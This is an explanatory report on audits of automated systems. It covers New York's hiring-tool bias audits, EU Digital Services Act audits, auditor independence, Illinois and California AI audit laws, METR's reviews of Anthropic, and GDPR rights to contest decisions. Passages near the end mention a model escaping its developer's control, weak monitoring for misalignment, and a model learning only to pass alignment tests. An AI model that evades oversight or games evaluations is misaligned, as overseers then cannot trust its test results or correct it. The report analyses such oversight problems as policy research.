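selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

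Suppose a tool selects 54 of the 200 applicants known to belong to one group, or 27%, and 30% of the most-selected group. The published ratio of the two rates is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them, that group's rate would be 54/250, or 21.6%, and the ratio would be 0.72. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the rate would be 41.6% and the ratio 1.39.

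In the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the missing applicants come from one group. The researchers accept that this is unlikely. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves many apparently good results in doubt.

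Even the simple definition of the impact ratio caused confusion. Since the divisor is the highest group's rate, no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so results for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders were often missing.

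### Whether the audits came back each year

A yearly audit can reveal drift only if the employer repeats it with new data on an identifiable system. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The lack of a successor for the other 12 is not necessarily a breach, because an employer that had stopped using its tool would not need a second audit. But some of the successors appeared to use data from the same period as the first audit, which would prevent them from detecting any later change.

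The reports also made year-to-year changes hard to interpret. Many lacked a version number or any other sign of whether the vendor had altered the tool. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish, and in 62% they could not tell which jobs it covered. Some employers and auditors overwrote the previous report by posting the new one at the same web address. The researchers lost one report because its publisher removed it before they had saved a proper copy.

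Some companies presented the audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools for which most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The law did not require a pass or fail verdict, so the auditor chose its own test.

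### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mainly waited for complaints. It received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post. In June 2025, the commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga also said that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

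The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. The department's guidance asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which applicants who never received a notice would seldom know. Complainants also had trouble reaching the department. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

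The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one breach. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential breaches, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the publication of results. These were not final legal findings, but the difference is large given that the documents were mostly public. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

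Academics and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the department took the 32 companies from those lists. These employers had at least tried to comply, so the review missed the larger problem of employers that use a covered tool and publish nothing.

Sources disagree on whether the department could have pursued those employers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department's own review shows that it can at least search company websites and ask questions, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas.

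Weak enforcement also removes most of the deterrent. Suppose the city had a 1% chance of catching an employer that broke the law every day for a year. The expected penalty would be 1% of $547,500, or $5,475. The employer would also save the price of an audit and avoid publishing evidence that others could use against it.

The department replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, closer reviews of bias audits, and monitoring of whether employers renew them each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to investigate all the potential breaches the Comptroller's staff had found.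 Timko and Schmidt, who describe this reply, work for DCI Consulting, which sells Local Law 144 audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

The department has since gained more money and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission who took over around the start of 2026. In May, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026) reported an authorised staff of 561, the highest in the department's history, though only 409 of those posts were filled. It listed cases against delivery apps, restaurant franchises, employment agencies and a car dealer, but did not mention Local Law 144.

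Interest in hiring tools shows some signs of growing. By November, WilmerHale was advising companies to list the ones they use, because the department had named algorithmic decision-making as a priority and created a research and analytics division. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. Connecticut has drawn on New York's audit law but left out the audit. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), Connecticut's new law requires employers to give notice from October 2027 and lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases.

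### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, gives the companies it regulates less discretion. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 37 requires each designated service to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company must give the auditor access to data and premises, answer questions, and not try to influence the result.

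The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act and any commitments it has made under the Act's codes of conduct. Some duties are fairly concrete, such as maintaining a searchable public archive of advertisements. Others are very broad, such as assessing the "systemic" risks that the company's service creates and taking steps to reduce them. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) lists four groups of these risks: illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, effects on democratic processes, and harm to interests such as public health. It notes that the law does not specify how to assess complex algorithms for such risks.

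For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the company complied, "positive with comments" means it complied but the auditor has remarks or suggests improvements, and "negative" means it did not comply. Under the Commission's rules for these audits, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor could not examine something or reach an opinion on it, the auditor has to explain why in the report.

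If the audit opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable. Within a month, the company must adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out. It may reject a recommendation, but it must then justify the refusal and describe what it will do instead. Employers in New York have no comparable duty to respond to an audit.

The company must publish the audit report, its response and its risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information and details that would create security risks, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the full versions, so the regulator doesn't have to search company websites for audits the way the researchers in New York had to.

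Large companies published the first round of reports in November 2024. Ernst & Young audited Google's services and Meta's Facebook and Instagram, KPMG audited TikTok, and the consulting firm FTI audited X. Terzis and colleagues had warned that traditional audit firms would bring standardised methods and tight timetables that could weaken more ambitious algorithm audits. Ernst & Young was also the financial auditor of Meta and Google's parent company, an arrangement the DSA does not forbid. Hartmann and colleagues see a risk of "audit washing" whenever an auditor works under contract for the company it examines.

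The useful information in an audit is the conclusion for each duty, the evidence behind it, and the company's response. Counting negative conclusions would be a poor way to rank the platforms, because a marketplace has to check its traders while a search engine does not, and auditors can set different benchmarks for a duty as vague as reducing systemic risk. The overall opinion is an even cruder measure, since a platform receives a negative one whether it fails one minor duty or ten major ones.

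The yearly cycle is also slow. The first group of platforms came under the rules at the end of August 2023. If a platform broke a duty that September, the public might not have learned of it from an audit until the end of November 2024, almost 15 months later. The auditor and the company would have known sooner, and the company could have corrected the fault before publication, but users had no right to see the findings until then.

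### What the Commission found on its own

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, less than four months after X's duties had started, and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024. Both steps came before the first round of audit reports appeared, so the case did not begin with an audit. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had breached the Act.

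The decision concerned three breaches. X sold its blue "verified" checkmark to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who was behind the account, which the Commission considered deceptive. Its advertising archive was slow, difficult to use and missing important information, such as who had paid for an advertisement. X also obstructed researchers entitled to study its public data, partly through terms of service that prohibited them from collecting it automatically.

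People outside the company could observe much of this. Anybody could buy a checkmark or search the archive, and a researcher could apply for data and record the answer. An auditor with access to the company's records should also be able to find such faults. A harder test for an audit is a fault that outsiders cannot see, such as a recommendation algorithm that promotes harmful posts to teenagers, or a risk assessment that leaves out what the company's staff have discovered.

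The Commission reached similar conclusions about other companies undergoing yearly audits. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data, and that Meta's system for reporting illegal content was confusing. In May 2025 it had criticised TikTok's advertising archive. TikTok then offered to show advertisements in full, update the archive within 24 hours and add search options, and the Commission made those commitments binding in December 2025. This improvement came from a regulator that could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

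An auditor has no such power. The company must reply to a negative conclusion, but it may dispute the conclusion and propose something else. A positive conclusion does not protect the company from the Commission. But audits recur every year and cover every duty, while the Commission took almost two years to reach its decision on X. Audits could therefore be most useful for duties that the Commission has not had time to investigate, and for checking later whether a company has kept its promises.

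### Faults in the idea and faults in the laws

The two laws differ on most of the points where New York's went wrong.

| | New York's Local Law 144 | Article 37 of the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | In practice, the employer | The Commission, based on user numbers |
| What the auditor examines | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Compliance with each duty in the Act |
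| What counts as failing | Nothing | Breach of any one duty |
| What must follow a bad result | Nothing | A written response within a month |
| Who receives the report | The public, as a summary on the employer's or vendor's website | The Commission, the national regulator and, with some omissions, the public |

The worst problems with New York's law come from how it was drafted. A yearly audit law need not let employers decide whether it covers them, and it could set a passing score or at least require an explanation for a low ratio. The city could forbid auditors to reuse old data or pool unrelated jobs. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would post it on a central website. Old reports would remain available, and each would give the tool's version number and the dates of its data. These changes would let an outsider compare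 results from year to year.

Other failures came from enforcement rather than the law's wording. The helpline sent complaints to the wrong agency, and the department overlooked problems in audits it had already collected. But the council had given a complicated statistical law to a department without AI expertise and provided no money for it. Better drafting would also have made enforcement easier. With a register of covered tools, a clerk could have spotted every overdue audit. Without one, the department would have had to investigate an employer's hiring process just to learn whether the employer needed an audit.

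Even a well-drafted and well-enforced law would have some weaknesses. Audits would still be a year apart, individual applicants would still get no answers, and auditors would still depend on information that people may refuse to give. New York could let auditors estimate the race of applicants who did not state it, but that would add errors and raise privacy concerns.

Neither law has yet provided a fair test of whether yearly audits reduce harm. In New York, so few employers published audits that Wright and colleagues considered it impossible to know whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. The EU combines audits with investigations, fines and research access, so it is hard to attribute an improvement to any one of them. A regulator could isolate the effect of audits by requiring them first at randomly chosen companies, then comparing error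 rates or selection rates there with those at companies not yet required to have audits.

Publication had some value even in New York, because it gave outside researchers enough material to discover the random test data, the missing applicants and the reused records. Their lists then showed the city which companies to check.

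## Who should do the audits, and what do the 2026 American laws require?

Under New York's hiring law and the Digital Services Act, the company that needs an audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and supplies much of the evidence. Illinois adopted a similar arrangement in July 2026, when it became the first American state to require yearly audits of the largest AI developers. California followed in September with laws about who may audit AI systems and by what standards.

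### Why a paid auditor may go easy on a client

An auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the client. Suppose an audit firm earns $200,000 a year in profit from an AI developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report has a 50% chance of making the developer switch firms, writing one costs the auditor an expected $500,000. If a false clean report has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $10 million for an honest report to be more profitable.

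The conflict gets worse when the auditor also sells the client other services. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, and its audited accounts turned out to have concealed large debts.

Auditors also depend on what the client shows them. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. The testing company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, but its audits covered procedures and documents, not the implants. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, so PIP could hide the industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too.

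### How to make auditors more independent

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when firms no longer choose their auditors. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, but the researchers measured pollution themselves and found that 59% did.

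The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants, assigned their auditors, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assigning auditors would achieve alone.

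In the example of the AI developer, assigning the auditor removes the $500,000 cost of a critical report. If the developer still chose the auditor but repeat checks raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 50%, a penalty of just over $1 million would be enough to outweigh that cost. But repeat checks work best when there is something definite to measure, such as the emissions from a chimney. Two auditors may disagree about how to test an AI model for a dangerous ability.

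An accrediting body checks an auditor's competence and can withdraw its approval. A dishonest auditor that lost its approval would lose all its clients instead of one. The auditor still depends on the firms it audits, so accreditation helps only if somebody looks for bad audits. After the Enron scandal, the United States created a board in 2002 to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies. The same law barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

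Manheim and colleagues propose something similar for AI in their 2024 paper *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*. Their board would keep revising audit methods as the technology changes. They think issuing standards without such a board can do harm, because organisations will produce many inconsistent standards that developers ignore.

Government could also do the audits itself. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 paper by Stein and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes from other industries. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings, because the information is sensitive and the developer's claims are expensive to verify. Private firms under public oversight could handle audits of governance and security. The paper estimates that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds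 of public employees for this work.

A public auditor without enough staff may come to rely on the company it audits. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

Outside researchers can test an AI system without a contract from its provider, so they have no client to lose. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed it. But outsiders can examine only what the public can reach, and they need legal protection if a provider's terms forbid testing. *Outsider Oversight*, a 2022 paper by Raji and colleagues, examines audits in finance, health and environmental protection. It concludes that requiring audits is unlikely to make AI developers accountable unless lawmakers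 also design the surrounding institutions well.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, requires audits only of "large frontier developers". A developer qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins (2026) reports that the governor signed the Act on 7 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later. A company that first qualifies after the audit duty starts has 90 days before it applies.

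The Act deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

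From 2028 each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, reduces the danger, protects the model from theft, and handles risks from using the model internally. The company writes the framework itself, and the Act doesn't set the level of ability at which a model counts as dangerous or how much risk is acceptable.

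The yearly audit mainly checks whether the company keeps these promises. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will review every test for biological-weapons knowledge before a release. If it skips a review, the auditor should report a deviation. But if the company promised only a weak test and ran it, the auditor could find full compliance. A company may therefore promise less than it could deliver, especially since failing to follow its own framework is an offence.

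The auditor also checks the other duties in the same section of the Act, which include publishing a report with each new model, sending the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and not making misleading statements about safety. The duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the required audit does not cover them. The duties to have a framework and to retain an auditor begin on the same day, so the first audits may have little to examine under Illinois law.

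The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not specify whether "materials" includes the model itself, or whether the auditor can question staff. An auditor who sees only documents cannot check whether the company's tests measured what the company claimed.

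The Act bars the company and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and bans payment that depends on the results. The auditor must have worked with experts in the safety of frontier models and must disclose conflicts of interest. But the company chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. It also did not create a licence for auditors or a body to inspect their work.

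The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and explain the auditor's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

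The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. This requirement is weaker than the Digital Services Act's, which gives the Commission the full report. If a company wrongly redacted an embarrassing finding, officials might not be able to tell.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, these amounts equal 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. The Act does not require a company to adopt the auditor's recommendations, but deviating from the framework is a violation, so an honest audit report could give the Attorney General much of the evidence for a case.

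### California's rules for auditors

By July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI, though lawmakers had tried several times. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the attempts. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, would have required a yearly outside audit, but the final law did not. Bills on companion chatbots and on bias in health care also lost their audit clauses.

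Business groups had told lawmakers that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures and rules of conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was that no system existed for deciding who may audit and how. SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, address that problem first.

AB 1405 provides the register of auditors. SB 813, in the version that went before the committee in July, creates a seven-member commission to write the standards. One member comes from a larger AI business and one from a smaller one. The other five represent accountancy, academic AI safety research, civil society, workers and the Attorney General. The state must set up the commission by July 2027.

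The commission writes two sets of standards. An auditor using the minimum standard checks whether a system meets California law. An auditor using the advanced standard checks whether it substantially exceeds the law and whether it needs continued monitoring or periodic reassessment. Only an auditor that shows particular expertise can be designated an "independent verification organization", able to assess systems at the advanced level. The commission also decides when an auditor should lose its registration, considering factors such as conflicts of interest and misleading reports.

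This text regulates auditors and the standards they use. It does not require a developer or deployer to have an audit, so any such duty would have to come from another law. Failing to meet the commission's standards does not by itself make a company liable for harm.

Illinois has therefore required audits without setting up a system for approving auditors. California has started to build such a system but does not require audits. An Illinois auditor could apply California's standards if the two states' rules worked together, but neither law requires that.

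### Federal proposals

In June 2026, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft that combines both approaches. It was still a discussion draft when the California committee described it in July. Companies that signed a White House accord on advanced AI later pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but their pledge does not create a statutory duty.

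| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813, July text | Federal discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes, every six months |
| Who approves the auditor? | Nobody | The state | A federal centre, through a licence |
| What does the auditor assess? | Compliance, mainly with the developer's own framework | Compliance with state law, or performance above it | Compliance and whether the framework is adequate |
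| What access does the law promise? | Necessary materials | None specified | Unredacted materials, records and staff |

The draft would let an auditor judge whether the framework itself was good enough, which would address the problem of weak tests in Illinois. The federal centre would receive the results and could refer cases to the Attorney General.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Before any of these laws required it, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, review parts of its safety reports. In these reviews, METR judges whether the developer's models are safe enough, which is a harder question than the Illinois auditors will have to answer.

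Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm from more limited kinds of misalignment.

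Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and its comments did not change METR's conclusions.

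METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the overall risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that METR's methods would have detected a higher risk.

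Their agreement therefore holds only for a short time. If the risk is low because the models are limited, somebody has to check again when the models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same. In a June progress report, METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than checking one model at its public release, which was then the usual practice.

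An earlier review shows that outside reviewers can catch weaknesses in a company's evidence. In a February report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research in a way that could lead to catastrophe, relying partly on a survey of how people inside the company used them. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests. Anthropic was expected to revise the public version of the report.

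By November, METR had much wider access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers advance faster. METR could tell readers that the redactions affected its findings, but readers cannot check the redacted evidence.

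The reviews have been more critical than one would expect from a friendly auditor, but Anthropic chose METR and agreed to give it access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the company can withdraw that access, that METR's roughly 35 employees are far too few, and that social ties between the two organisations would disqualify an accountant. METR has disclosed such ties, and it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies. It takes no money from AI companies for its services but accepts free use of their models.

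Anthropic announced in October that METR would have access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. These rules address some of the objections, but they are voluntary, so the company can abandon them. A legal duty like the one in Illinois would require a developer to have an auditor, though the developer could still replace an auditor who criticized it.

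### Do audits merely reassure?

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there are no generally accepted tests for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A model that scores well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass the test. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, also thinks developers' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2026), in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, agrees that assessing AI systems remains an open problem, but expects outsiders to bring fewer conflicts of interest and broader expertise.

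One reply is that an auditor can do useful work without solving this problem, since checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, and ran them before the release, is ordinary audit work. But the public may take a clean report as proof that a model is safe, when it shows only that the company followed its own plan. PIP's certificates misled people in a similar way, because they covered the company's procedures rather than the silicone patients cared about.

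Clear wording could reduce the danger, though it helps careful readers more than people who see only a headline. Illinois bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that presented a compliance audit as proof of safety might break the law, unless it had acted reasonably and in good faith. California's commission must publish a notice that its standards are not a state endorsement of any system.

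Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluator. Competing developers could also learn from each other's safety methods. METR took this approach when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, though it did not publish its code or prompts. Publishing evidence reduces the need to trust the auditor, but it conflicts with the secrecy that Illinois allows. The November redactions removed a lot of information even though the company cooperated.

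The shortage of auditors is a stronger objection to auditing every hiring filter than to the Illinois law, which applies to a few very large developers. Even for the audits that law requires, few people are both technically skilled and independent of the industry. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a June 2026 proposal by Anthropic that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange a common fund for them. A common fund would resemble the central payment in Gujarat, provided the developers did not also choose who received the money.

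Developers of this size are unlikely to have trouble paying for an audit. A $5 million audit would cost the smallest company covered by the Illinois law 1% of its revenue. Conflicting rules could cost more. The industry group TechNet objected to SB 813 partly because other states were developing different systems for approving auditors. Under the bill's July text, the commission must follow existing standards where practicable and accept audits prepared for similar laws. Illinois would let a developer comply by following a federal rule that the state had designated as equivalent, including its audit requirements.

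The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become evidence in lawsuits and help regulators find weaknesses. That evidence may be the most useful thing an audit produces for an injured person.

### What the laws give affected people

The Illinois Act does not let individuals sue over violations, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact. Anyone can read the published audit reports and tell the state about a "critical safety incident". Officials must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Developers must give people a way to contact them but do not have to answer.

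These provisions would not help the applicants whom pymetrics's filter turned away. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover biased hiring, and a company that builds a hiring filter would rarely have trained a frontier model. AB 1018, a California bill still pending in July, comes closer to helping them because it would require developers of systems used in consequential decisions to hire outside auditors and publish a summary of the findings.

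SB 813 gives civil society and workers one seat each on its commission, and the advanced standards must take account of the people a system affects. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the commission's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A company could use a favourable audit in its defence, and the injured person could use an unfavourable one if they could get it.

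## What can one person do about an automated decision?

Someone harmed by an automated decision needs a way to change it without waiting for an audit. Suppose a woman in Germany applies online for a loan of €10,000, and the bank refuses her within seconds. A credit agency had given her a low score because it had recorded another person's unpaid debt as hers. To fix this, she has to find out that an automated system was involved, get reasons she can use, and reach someone with the power to change the result. If the same mix-up affects other people, somebody also has to correct it for them.

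### Who made the decision?

In the EU, a person's main protection against an automated decision is Article 22 of the GDPR. It prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

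Companies have to tell people about automated decisions, but they usually do it in a privacy policy that few applicants read. A loan applicant may also not know whom to challenge when a bank refused the loan but a credit agency calculated the score.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but would not disclose the factors or their weights. It argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. If the Court had agreed, she could not have used Article 22 against SCHUFA, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

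A bank can still argue that it gave more weight to income or employment, and the applicant cannot see its records. New York's hiring law has a similar weakness. A bank can also avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal. Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, but an applicant cannot tell how long the employee spent on her file.

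### Reasons she can use

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. In February 2025 the Court explained what this means in a case about the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile-phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer's finances as too weak.

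The Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. Showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough. For example, the agency might tell the loan applicant that she would have passed without the unpaid debt of €2,400, so that she knows which record to dispute.

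An explanation of what would have changed a decision can be true but useless. Telling an applicant "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for ten years" gives her nothing to correct. Several changes might each have reversed the result, and the company has some freedom to choose which to mention.

A company can't withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the customer may see. This takes time. The ruling in Luxembourg came more than five years after an Austrian court found, in October 2019, that the customer was entitled to more information.

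The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act will apply even when a human makes the final decision, so it will cover some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

### A reviewer who can change the result

According to the authorities' guidelines, the person who reviews a decision must have the authority and competence to change it. A call-centre employee who can only read out the score does not qualify. At a bank that follows the agency's score automatically, even a loan officer may be unable in practice to depart from it, and the agency can't grant the loan, although it can correct the score.

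The bank has one month to tell the applicant what it has done about her request, and can extend this by two more months. Article 22 does not suspend the refusal in the meantime or tell the reviewer when to overturn it. It also doesn't oblige the bank to lend, so she may use her right successfully and still be refused, for example if the bank corrects an error but then turns her down because of her income.

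Other parts of the GDPR require the agency to correct the record and, unless this is impossible or disproportionately difficult, to inform each company that received the wrong data. This helps her with other lenders. But if the agency's software confuses people who share a name and date of birth, correcting her file doesn't fix the software. The general duty to keep data accurate arguably requires the agency to look for other victims, but the applicant would have trouble finding out whether it had.

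In *Expert opinion*, Edwards (2022) criticised a draft of the AI Act that gave affected people no way to challenge a system, and proposed an ombudsman who could group complaints from across the EU and look for patterns. The final Act added a right to complain to an authority, but not the ombudsman.

### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU data laws. The new text would list the circumstances in which a company may make fully automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

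Governments also had doubts. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise among the member states dropped the change. A second compromise, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition but clarified when automation is "necessary" for a contract. A bank would not have to show that only a machine could make the decision. The data-protection authorities had read the exception more narrowly, so the clarification would make it easier for a bank to automate refusals. The applicant could still demand human intervention afterwards.

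The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament had not settled its own, and *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports more than 1,000 proposed amendments there. Negotiations on a final text cannot start until Parliament has a position, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

### The theory of a right to contest

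Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, make the main theoretical case for such rights. They observe that American proposals for regulating AI focused on checking systems in advance and as a whole. They argue that individuals should also have a right to challenge decisions, based on due process, the legal principle that an authority must treat people fairly before taking something important from them.

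Part of the argument is about accuracy. The loan applicant knows that the debt isn't hers, and no test of the model on thousands of files would reveal that. The other part is about dignity, since a person should be able to answer a judgement about them even if the answer changes nothing. American courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of an extra safeguard against the burden on the authority. Suppose a review costs a lender €40, and one appeal in five uncovers a wrongful refusal that would have cost the applicant €500. The average benefit is €100 per review, which exceeds the cost even without counting dignity.

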